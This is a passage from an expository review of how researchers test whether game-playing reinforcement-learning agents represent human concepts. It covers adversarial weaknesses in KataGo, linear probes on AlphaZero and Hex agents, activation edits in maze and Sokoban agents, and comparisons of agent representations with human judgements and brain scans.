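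Attempts at repair have had limited success. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. This soon defeated the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues kept training new ones. They tested three kinds of repair, and at 65,536 visits none was secure:

- **Training on ring positions.** A new opponent won 27% of games against the December 2023 network, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another won 56% against the stronger network of May 2024, after the developer had added further positions.
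- **Repeated attack and defence.** After nine rounds of training against new opponents, the defended program still lost 42% of games to the last one.
- **A different architecture.** KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer instead. It lost 78% of games.

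The last result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. For people, the new rings were only subtly different from the old ones and no harder to handle. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general.

### Cases nobody has tested

Suppose a game has 30 kinds of situation, and an agent sorts 20 of them into members and non-members of a category as people do. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort the other ten, and only one matches the human way. These ways aren't equally likely, since networks learn some rules more easily than others, but the easiest rule to learn may be "move right" rather than the human one. Testing on more levels, like training on more levels, helps only if they include new kinds of situation.

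Such a difference can stay hidden for a long time. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

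## Reading named concepts out of a network and checking that the agent uses them

Behavioural tests can't cover every case, and they often don't show whether an agent that runs past a coin has failed to recognise it or is pursuing something else. The agent's activations can help answer this. If they differ reliably between images with and without a coin, the agent has at least registered the coin, even if it runs past it.

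### How a linear probe works

Most studies of this kind use a linear probe, which predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations. Suppose we want to know whether a chess network registers that the player to move is in check. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program that knows the rules labels a large set of positions, half with check and half without.
2. The experimenter feeds each position to the network and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, z.
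3. A fitting procedure chooses a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for check and low otherwise. The network itself doesn't change.
4. The experimenter tests the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting.

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here w·z is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the layer had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and 0 and b = −1, then w·z + b would be 2 and the predicted probability of check would be about 0.88. For a concept that comes in degrees, such as how far ahead a player is in material, the probe leaves out σ and predicts w·z + b.

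McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted their probes by minimising

(1/N) Σ [g(z_n) − c_n]² + λ(Σ|w_i| + |b|)

where c_n is the correct label for position n and N is the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how heavy it is. The result is a probe that relies on only a few activations. The researchers wanted a simple probe because a powerful one could work out for itself, from nothing more than the positions of the pieces, whether the king is in check. A good score would then tell us about the probe and not about the network.

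The penalty can also cause a probe to miss a concept that the network represents. Suppose the network fully represents capturable enemy queens with 64 activations, one for each square, and each activation rises when an enemy queen on its square can be captured. Queens stand on some squares much more often than on others, so a probe that is penalized for every weight may use only the activations for the common squares. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

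On a balanced set of positions, guessing is right half the time, so McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy to

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For concepts that come in degrees they used

r² = 1 − Σ(c_n − g(z_n))² / Σ(c_n − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept, so a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

A probe may score high even if the network has done little to compute the concept. Suppose a probe on a middle layer is right 90% of the time, which gives s = 0.8. A probe fitted directly to the network's input, a list of which piece stands where, might already be right 80% of the time, which gives s = 0.6. Only the difference of 0.2 would then reflect computation by the network.

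A probe can find a concept in a network that did not learn it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on small chessboards. At the very start of training, probes could already read from their network for a 6 by 6 board which side had more material and whether there was a threat of checkmate. They attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward. An untrained network already mixes its input into thousands of new combinations, and some of these may happen to let a probe read a concept. To find out what training added, researchers need to compare the trained network with the same network before training.

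A network, trained or not, can make information about the board easier to extract, but it cannot add information that the input lacks. A photograph with its pixels scrambled by a known rule, for example, contains everything the original did, but nobody could recognise a face in it. A probe measures how easily a concept can be extracted from the network's activations using only a weighted sum.

### What probes found in AlphaZero

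AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network outputs a value estimate for the position and a probability for each move, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. With the search, it plays far better than any person. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, without the search. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block ends in 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board.

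The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They took 93 such functions from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote its position evaluation by hand. These functions measure quantities such as material, mobility and king safety, with separate versions for each side and for different phases of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including functions that test whether a player is in check, has a passed pawn or can capture the enemy queen.

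For concepts that come in degrees, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the examples, which left about 50,000 to 100,000 positions for fitting. They repeated this for every concept and every block, using many versions of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. As controls, they fitted some probes to the raw input and trained others to predict random numbers in place of a concept. If a probe could predict random numbers, its success with a real concept would not be evidence that the network represented that concept. When Hammersborg and Strümke ran a similar check with random labels, their probes scored about 0 in every layer.

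Starting at about 32,000 training steps, many concepts became much easier to read from the network. The probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other quantities, did badly at first, but after 64,000 steps its r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block onward. A second training run gave similar results.

Scores for checks and queen captures also rose over the early blocks, as expected. Each filter in the network covers only 3 by 3 squares, so information about a bishop at one end of a diagonal must pass through several layers to reach the other end. The score for a threat of checkmate rose through the whole network. This concept applies when the opponent could give mate at once if it were their turn, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even without the search.

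The input control mattered for simple concepts. The total value of one player's pieces was easy to read at every layer, in the raw input, and at every stage of training, so being able to read it is not evidence of what AlphaZero learned. The difference between the two players' totals became readable only with training.

Some concepts were hard to read from any block, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop, and a few scored close to zero throughout. Most of these concepts involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues point out that the board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a pawn concept may need more weights and be affected more by the penalty. Another possible reason is that AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, and a pawn count that helps a person talk about a position may not help a network choose a move. The probe results can't be used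 to distinguish between these explanations.

In well-trained networks, threats, material difference and imbalance (a comparison of which types of piece each side has) were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later ones. The network may use these concepts for an intermediate result and then discard them, or later blocks may encode them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that AlphaZero had never computed them.

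### When a probe's errors are informative

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest squared errors, using the tenth block of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often without an exchange.

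The likely explanation is that the two programs search differently. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to evaluate the position as it stands. The probe had probably picked up the threat to the queen from AlphaZero's activations. A stronger player would agree with AlphaZero's evaluation, since a position in which you are about to lose your queen for nothing is bad regardless of the material count.

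This case came from the first combination of concept, block and training stage the researchers tried, not from a search for a striking one. They still expect most probe errors to be ordinary failures of the probe.

### Do an engine's functions stand for human concepts?

The queen captures raise a doubt about the reference itself. If AlphaZero disagrees with Stockfish's score, it doesn't follow that AlphaZero disagrees with people.

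Stockfish's functions are useful as a reference because they existed before anyone looked inside AlphaZero's network. They are also exact, and a computer can apply them to 100,000 positions overnight. But many are programmers' formulas for things players judge by eye. King safety, for example, combines the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the shelter its pawns provide, and various penalties. Another version of Stockfish weighs these factors differently, and McGrath and colleagues note that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's.

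This makes low scores for the complex functions hard to interpret. The probe for threats did relatively badly, although the probes for two specific threats, checkmate and the capture of a queen, did well. AlphaZero may represent threats much as people do but value them differently from Stockfish, or the information may be spread too thinly across the network for a penalised probe to detect.

The simpler functions are better stand-ins for human concepts. Any club player applies "in check" as the program does, and "passed pawn" in nearly the same way. For king safety, players' judgements would be a fairer reference. Players could rate the same few thousand positions before anyone fitted a probe. This would be slower, and the players would disagree, but their ratings would measure the human concept rather than one program's approximation of it.

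McGrath and colleagues brought in one human expert, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen any of the measurements. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, that the version from 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This fits another of the measurements, in which the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from six of Stockfish's functions. Material began to count in the prediction at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

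Testing a network against a list of functions can also find only concepts that somebody put on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

### A readable concept may be a correlate, or go unused

A probe that scores well may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose that in most human games a queen is open to capture only when it is far from home. A probe could then use a feature for "queen far from home" to predict quite accurately whether the queen can be captured. Testing on more positions from the same games doesn't help, so, as with the pigeons, the experimenter has to construct cases in which the concept and its likely proxies don't occur together. A probe for living groups in KataGo, the Go program that misjudges rings, would probably have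 scored very well on ordinary games.

The probe may also have found the right concept in activations that don't affect what the agent does. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only correlation. The agreement in timing between the probes, the value estimate and Kramnik's verdict is limited evidence that AlphaZero uses the concepts, because nearly everything about it was improving at that stage.

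An agent can also play well when a concept is hard to read from its network. Hammersborg and Strümke's agent for a 4-by-5 board learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result, yet "in check" remained hard to read from its network throughout training. They suggest that this is related to the proportion of moves that are legal on such a small board. The agent also searches ahead, which may handle many of the consequences of check without much help from the network.

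*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested separately whether an agent represents a concept and whether it uses it. The agent was trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Players learn to recognise patterns such as bridges and dead cells. In a bridge, a player's two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it.

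The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each of nine patterns and fitted probes. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board with the same fixed scramble, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then subtracted the accuracy of probes fitted to the scrambled boards from that of the original probes. To test whether the agent used the patterns, they built 100 boards per pattern on which it would win if it played the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. For dead cells and similar useless cells, they tested whether the agent left them empty.

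By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, and probes could detect them. Useless cells were harder to detect, and the agent still filled them in about 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the outcome unchanged. This is to be expected, because the agent is rewarded only for winning and so needs to tell useful cells from useless ones only while the game is undecided.

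The agent's play on these tests also began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search seems to have found the patterns first, and the network learned them later because it was trained to imitate the search. So an agent can behave as if it had a concept before anyone can read that concept from its network.

The researchers point out that they did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the same boards where its network fails to register it. The agent might also be able to pass every test of a helpful pattern with one general habit, blocking whatever chain the opponent is about to complete, although its success varied somewhat from pattern to pattern.

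### Changing the activations

Changing the network's activations tests more directly whether the agent uses a concept. The experimenter predicts how the agent would act if the concept applied, changes the activations that seem to encode it, and checks whether the agent acts as predicted. It is often impossible to change one concept through the input without changing others. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen under threat shields its own king from attack, so moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check.

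Such edits can settle questions about the maze agent that often headed for the corner instead of the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it didn't ignore the cheese altogether.

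About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and picked out 11 that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

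So this agent registered where the cheese was and used that information, even though it sometimes went to the corner. It had more than one goal, and how close the cheese was helped predict which one it would pursue. But the edits affected the agent less than moving the real cheese did. The network must have had other ways to track the cheese, just as the CoinRun agent must have had other ways to track buzzsaws, since weight edits only partly blinded it to them.

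### Reading and rewriting plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined probes and interventions. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning method. Its network has three main layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid, and it carries these activations over from one step to the next.

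The researchers guessed that an agent that plans would keep track of two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the level was over.

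The agent never pushes a box off most squares, and a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each value combines the share of the probe's answers that are correct (precision, P) with the share of true cases it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Averaging over the five values gives each the same weight, however rare it is. Their detailed results for the network's last layer and for the raw input work out at the following averages:

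| Concept | What the probe sees | Network | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | The square alone | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | The square and its neighbours | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | The square alone | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | The square and its neighbours | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The gaps are large, but the comparison somewhat favors the network, because its activations for a square can draw on the whole board, while a probe on the raw input uses only the contents of that square and perhaps the squares next to it. Comparing the agent with its own earlier stages is more informative. The two concepts became readable early in training, over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before its first move.

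When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent was forced to wait five steps at the start, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues rewrote them. A probe has one list of 32 weights for each value of a concept, and this list is also a direction in the space of activations. To make a square look more like "never", for instance, they added the list for "never" to the square's activations:

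z′ = z + w_never

The researchers built 25 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, then reflected and rotated them to make 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short path. The researchers added "never" to squares along the short path, and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

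| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly worked better, which is good evidence that the agent uses both concepts. But the random directions succeeded surprisingly often. For box routes in the first layer, they worked more than half as often as the probes' directions. This is understandable in a level with two routes, because any edit that spoils the short route without ruining the agent's play leaves the agent with the long one. The results for the agent's route also varied widely between the five random sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly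 at all.

Another experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers built 200 levels that the agent always fails because it pushes a nearby box onto a target, blocking a corridor it needs. They edited the agent's plan so that it would enter the corridor or push the box out of the way. These edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, whereas disrupting an agent at random should rarely make it better at a puzzle. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, edits to the agent's own route were highly successful, but edits to the box's route did no better than random ones.

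These may not be the concepts people use. The researchers chose them because they suit a game on a grid, and did not ask how people play. A person solving the same level presumably thinks "this box goes left, then down", which is close to what the arrows show. But people may plan in larger units, such as clearing a corridor, and we can't tell from the study whether the agent has anything similar.

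### Why an edit can push a network outside its normal range

During training, the later layers of a network receive only activations that real inputs produce. Training adjusts their weights to give good results for those activations but does not control what they compute for other activations.

Suppose two units in one layer always have equal activations, and a unit in the next layer computes ten times the difference between them. Its output has been zero throughout training, so the later weights were never trained on any other value. If an experimenter raises only one of the two units by 1, the output jumps to 10. The agent may start to behave strangely, even though no concept it uses has meaningfully changed.

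An edit can also be too large. Bush and colleagues multiplied the directions they added by a strength α and found that edits succeeded less often when α was too low or too high. A weak edit hardly changes what the network represents. They attribute the failure of strong edits to activations far from any the network normally produces. Editing more squares along the long route raised the success rate when α was low and lowered it when α was high.

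This makes both outcomes of an intervention ambiguous. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change as predicted, the feature may be unused, or the edit may have broken the computation that uses it. If the behaviour does change as predicted, the agent may have been using the feature, or the edit may have disrupted its behaviour in some other way. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size helps to rule out disruption. So does predicting a change that disruption is unlikely to cause, such as the agent solving a level it otherwise always fails.

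Taking activations from a real input, as Mini and colleagues did when they swapped channels between mazes, guarantees that each channel has values the network can produce. The combination may still be new, because the cheese channels come from one maze and everything else from another. In 11% of cases, the action changed even though the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the channels carry a little information about other things, but a mismatch between activations from the two mazes could also have contributed.

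## Comparing an agent's representations with human judgements and brains

Probes and edits test one named concept at a time. Another approach is to find which things an agent represents as alike and check whether people group them the same way. This tests similarity structure, one of the four ways a feature can match a human concept, and doesn't require a list of concepts. For the human side of the comparison, researchers have used people's judgements, eye movements and brain activity.

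### Representational similarity analysis

We can't compare an agent's activations directly with a brain scan, because a layer may have 512 units and a brain region thousands of voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain), and no unit corresponds to any particular voxel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by measuring how items relate to one another within each system, then comparing only those relations across systems. A 2025 tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, likens this to asking whether São Paulo and Madison, Wisconsin, have similar layouts despite their enormous difference in size.

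As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, the method describes each system by a table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. It has four steps:

1. The experimenter shows the same items to both systems and records the responses.
2. Within each system, the experimenter calculates how much the responses to each pair of items differ. For a network, this could be one minus the correlation between two activation patterns. For people, it could be a rating.
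3. The experimenter ranks the pairs in each system from most to least alike and correlates the two rankings.
4. To see how easily chance could produce the result, the experimenter shuffles the names of the items in one system and repeats the third step many times.

The method became popular after Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it in 2008 to compare people with monkeys. According to the review *Representational maps in the brain*, they showed both species pictures of animate and inanimate objects. They scanned the people's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and recorded from single neurons in the same region in the monkeys. The two tables of distances could be compared because they had the same rows and columns, one for each picture, even though no regression could have paired the neurons with voxels one to one.

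Human similarity judgements can also fill such a table. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a 2013 review, describes experiments in which the similarities between patterns in human visual cortex closely matched people's similarity judgements. For unfamiliar shapes, the brain patterns were closer to those judgements than to a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the images. Asking people which things look alike is therefore a reasonable and much cheaper alternative to scanning their brains.

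The four fruits from the earlier invented task show what the resulting number can hide. Suppose a greengrocer and an agent both rank the six possible pairs, with 1 for the most similar:

| Pair | Differs in | Greengrocer | Agent | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe apple, unripe apple | Ripeness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ripe tomato, unripe tomato | Ripeness | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ripe apple, ripe tomato | Species | 3 | 1 | 4 |
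| Unripe apple, unripe tomato | Species | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ripe apple, unripe tomato | Both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unripe apple, ripe tomato | Both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With d for the difference in rank and n for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 16)/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.54

The greengrocer sorts by species and the agent by ripeness, even though the correlation suggests moderate agreement. They agree only that fruits which differ in both ways are the least alike. If the agent ignored species, its ranks would contain ties and the correlation would be exactly 0. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so even the slightest sensitivity to species makes the agent rank the two pairs that differ in both ways as the least alike, which raises the correlation to about 0.5.

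The correlation of 0.54 would not be statistically significant in a test against chance, but only because there are so few fruits. Six of the 24 ways to assign the four names give a correlation at least that high. With a hundred fruits of the same four kinds, the correlation could easily be significant even though the agent and people were still sorting by different properties.

Comparing both systems with explicit alternatives is more useful. A table of distances based only on ripeness has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the agent's table and 0 with the greengrocer's, while for a table based only on species the correlations are 0 and 0.83.

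### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. For each voxel v, it computes

ŷ_v(t) = Σ_j w_vj x_j(t)

where x_j(t) is the activation of unit j at time t and w_vj is the weight the regression gives that unit. Blood flow, which is what functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures, lags several seconds behind the activity of neurons, so the experimenter delays the activations to match. The regression learns its weights from some of the scanning sessions and then predicts a session that it has not used. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

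This regression is much like a probe, with a voxel's activity in place of a concept's label, and it has some of the same weaknesses. It also measures something different from RSA. Suppose an agent's activations differ by 10 between ripe and unripe fruit but only by 0.1 between apples and tomatoes, and that some voxel is active for apples and inactive for tomatoes. RSA based on distances would show that the agent sorts mainly by ripeness. A regression can put a large weight on the small difference and predict the voxel perfectly. Experimenters often rescale all activations to the same spread before fitting, which makes this even easier. A high encoding score therefore means that a weighted sum of the agent's features can predict the voxel's activity, but the agent's representation may still be organised quite differently from the brain's.

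### Deep Q-networks and people playing Atari games

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned only six people as they played three Atari games, and predicted their brain activity from the hidden layers of a DQN. The DQN's features resembled activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head to the parietal cortex near the top and helps turn what we see into movements. In Pong the DQN won by an average of 17.2 points, while the players' average results ranged from losing by about 3 points to winning by 1.5, so the resemblance did not depend on the DQN and the players being equally skilled.

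Cross and colleagues also found that the network's representations kept high-level features relevant to the game and dropped irrelevant sensory details, as one would expect of a state abstraction. This doesn't show that the features the network kept were the categories people use.

A later, larger study, *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026), compared three networks. The researchers scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and the racing game Enduro, one game per day. Each player practised for 35 minutes and then played five seven-minute sessions in the scanner. The researchers fed the screens each player had seen to a basic DQN and two later variants, Ape-X and SEED. All three start with three convolutional layers, and SEED adds a recurrent layer that carries forward information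 from earlier moments.

The hidden layers provided roughly 18,500 predictors, but each session produced only about 425 scans. Haberland and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, as McGrath's team had in its chess probes. All three networks predicted activity in the early visual cortex, posterior parietal cortex, and motor and premotor areas, with some success in the prefrontal cortex.

SEED's features predicted activity best in every region. The choice of network had a partial eta squared of 0.88, where 1 would mean no unexplained variation. SEED's advantage was therefore very consistent across players, though the correlations themselves could still be quite small. The networks' early layers predicted activity about equally well. SEED's advantage came mostly from the layer after the recurrent one, and it was larger in parietal and premotor cortex than in early visual cortex. Voxels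 in early visual cortex tended to match SEED's early layers, while those in higher regions tended to match its later layers. Earlier studies using DQNs without recurrence, including the one by Cross's team, had not found this ordering.

The recurrent layer may explain the difference between SEED and the DQN, but SEED also had more units, trained on about 40 billion frames compared with the DQN's 60 million, and scored 768 in Breakout compared with the DQN's 43. Testing this explanation would require training SEED with and without the recurrent layer on the same data.

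The controls are stronger evidence that the networks had learned something relevant. All three networks predicted brain activity better than the raw pixels did, and mostly better than the players' button presses, although in one small part of the motor cortex the presses did slightly better than the DQN and Ape-X. The architecture was not enough without training. Haberland and colleagues also point out that in the earlier study, a DQN trained on the game being played did better than both a DQN trained on a different game and a network trained to compress and reconstruct the images.

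All three networks made significantly better predictions in the dorsal regions than in the ventral ones, which belong to the pathway that handles object recognition and categorisation. This may be the most telling result for human categories. Haberland and colleagues warn that the regions differ in size and signal quality, but the pattern is plausible for agents that learned to steer a paddle and never had to name objects.

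In *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025), regressions on the networks' action values also predicted players' button presses, with average correlations ranging from 0.16 (DQN in Breakout) to 0.48 (SEED in Enduro). Good predictions of a person's presses did not necessarily come with good predictions of that person's brain activity.

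### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned people who were still working out the rules of the games, whereas players in the Atari studies had already practised. The 32 participants each played six games on a grid of coloured squares, with nine levels per game and one minute per level. In one game, Bait, players have to discover that some squares are deadly holes, that a box pushed into a hole fills it, and that a key opens the door.

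Tomov and colleagues compared the players' brain activity with two kinds of agent. One was a double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. The other, EMPA, infers explicit rules about what happens when objects of different kinds touch, and uses those rules to plan. Its theory is divided into kinds of object because its designers built in that vocabulary. The researchers found representations of the theory in prefrontal regions, and these grew briefly stronger when the theory changed. They concluded that the theory shapes predictions in visual areas, and that errors in those predictions lead the brain to revise the theory.

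EMPA's theory matched the brain better than the double DQN did, but the comparison was unfair. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found seven programming errors in the original double DQN, including one that limited it to two of its six actions when it explored at random. The original comparison also lacked an untrained network as a baseline. In Botos and colleagues' own analysis, EMPA's theory still predicted brain activity better in 19 of 23 regions, so its advantage seems to hold, though the correlations for both were tiny.

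The study mainly examined large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers gave seven of these models text descriptions of the screens that 21 of the participants had seen, then predicted the participants' brain activity from the models' activations at the end of each description. The strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual cortex. The best of the agents trained on the games, a planning agent called EfficientZero, stayed below 0.015. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance predicted, which is about 1% for 0.10 and about 0.02% for 0.015.

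Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, used the same scans but showed their models the actual frames. A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text, and an action model is a similar system with further training to operate software. Averaged over the whole cortex, the correlations for the main models were:

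| What the regression received | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Double DQN: how often it chose each action | 0.005 |
| EMPA: eight summary quantities, such as surprise | 0.013 |
| Action model: activations, no written prompt | 0.027 |
| Vision-language model: activations, no written prompt | 0.029 |
| Action model: activations, prompted about the game | 0.045 |
| Vision-language model: activations, prompted about the game | 0.047 |

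In both studies, the agents built for these games thus had the very low correlations, but for different reasons. The correlation of 0.005 is almost no evidence about the double DQN's features, because Oota and colleagues gave the regression only the distribution of the agent's actions. Botos and colleagues used hidden activations from a repaired double DQN with settings tuned separately for each game, so their result is harder to dismiss.

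Even so, the comparison may understate how similar the agents were to the players. The researchers trained a separate agent for each game but seem to have fitted one regression per person across all the games. The unit in the same position may respond to keys in one agent and birds in another, but the regression has to give it the same weight in both. A language model doesn't have this problem because it is the same network in every game. The DQNs in Haberland's study may have done better partly because the team fitted a separate regression for each game, and partly because the players were practised and the games were faster. Fitting the newer scans game by game would test whether the shared regression hid some of the similarity.

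The language models' advantage could have more than one source. Untrained versions of three of them scored about as low as the game-playing agents, and training raised the scores more than sixfold, so network size can't explain the advantage. The number of features can't explain it either, because the vision-language model still reached 0.021 when Oota's team cut its activations down to eight numbers to match EMPA. But these models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of human categories, and no experiment here separates the effect of that writing from any effect of reward training. The double DQN also learned very differently from people. In the game Zelda, people needed a median of 62 steps to win a level for the first time, and the double DQN needed 23,940.

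The language models' scores for predicting brain activity seem to reflect how they represent the current scene. In the study by Botos's team, including the rules in the prompt or removing half of the earlier observations made little difference to the predictions. The model that played best was not the best predictor of brain activity. In the other study, prompts about the game improved prediction in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions about two to two and a half times as much as in early visual cortex. Most of the control prompts with scrambled words or simple descriptions of the picture worked less well.

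A correlation of 0.10 has to be judged against the highest possible score, because brain scans are noisy and even a perfect model could not reach 1. Researchers usually estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by repeating a stimulus and checking how well the brain's responses agree. If the ceiling were 0.20, a score of 0.10 would be half of what is achievable. Botos and colleagues report no ceiling because no two players see the same game. On the first level of Bait, half the players had made a unique sequence of moves within four steps. As a rough guide, they note that in an earlier study of people listening to stories, a language model predicted some of the same regions about equally well, with correlations of about 0.04 in part of the frontal cortex. They suggest that future experiments have players repeat levels they have mastered, or watch replays of their own games.

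### Changing the training signal

Training the same network on the same images with different training signals would test whether reward itself makes features more or less like those in a brain. Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) ran part of this test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*. They trained eight networks with nearly identical architectures. Six were DQNs that learned different tasks in the shooting game Doom, such as shooting monsters, collecting health packs or finding the way through a maze. The other two learned to label images. A ninth, untrained network served as a baseline.

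The brain data came from macaques. The researchers used regressions to predict the activity of 205 neurons in two early visual areas, V1 and V2, which respond mainly to edges and textures, and of 256 neurons in two higher areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Activity patterns for different kinds of object become easy to separate in the inferior temporal cortex.

In V1 and V2, two of the DQNs came close to the better of the two label-trained networks. In the higher areas, both label-trained networks beat every DQN, though in V4 every DQN beat the untrained network. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that the Doom tasks may not have required the agents to separate one kind of object from another. This agrees with the Atari study, where predictions were weaker for the ventral regions.

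However, the networks differed in their training images as well as their training signals. The researchers trained the better label-trained network on photographs of objects and textures chosen to resemble the test images, and they regarded that network as an upper limit. The DQNs had seen only the corridors and monsters of Doom. The other label-trained network had learned from a standard set of small photographs and did worse than the untrained network in V1 and V2, so training images evidently matter a great deal. Among the six DQNs, the one trained on the simplest shooting task did much worse in V1 and inferior temporal cortex than one trained on a harder task.

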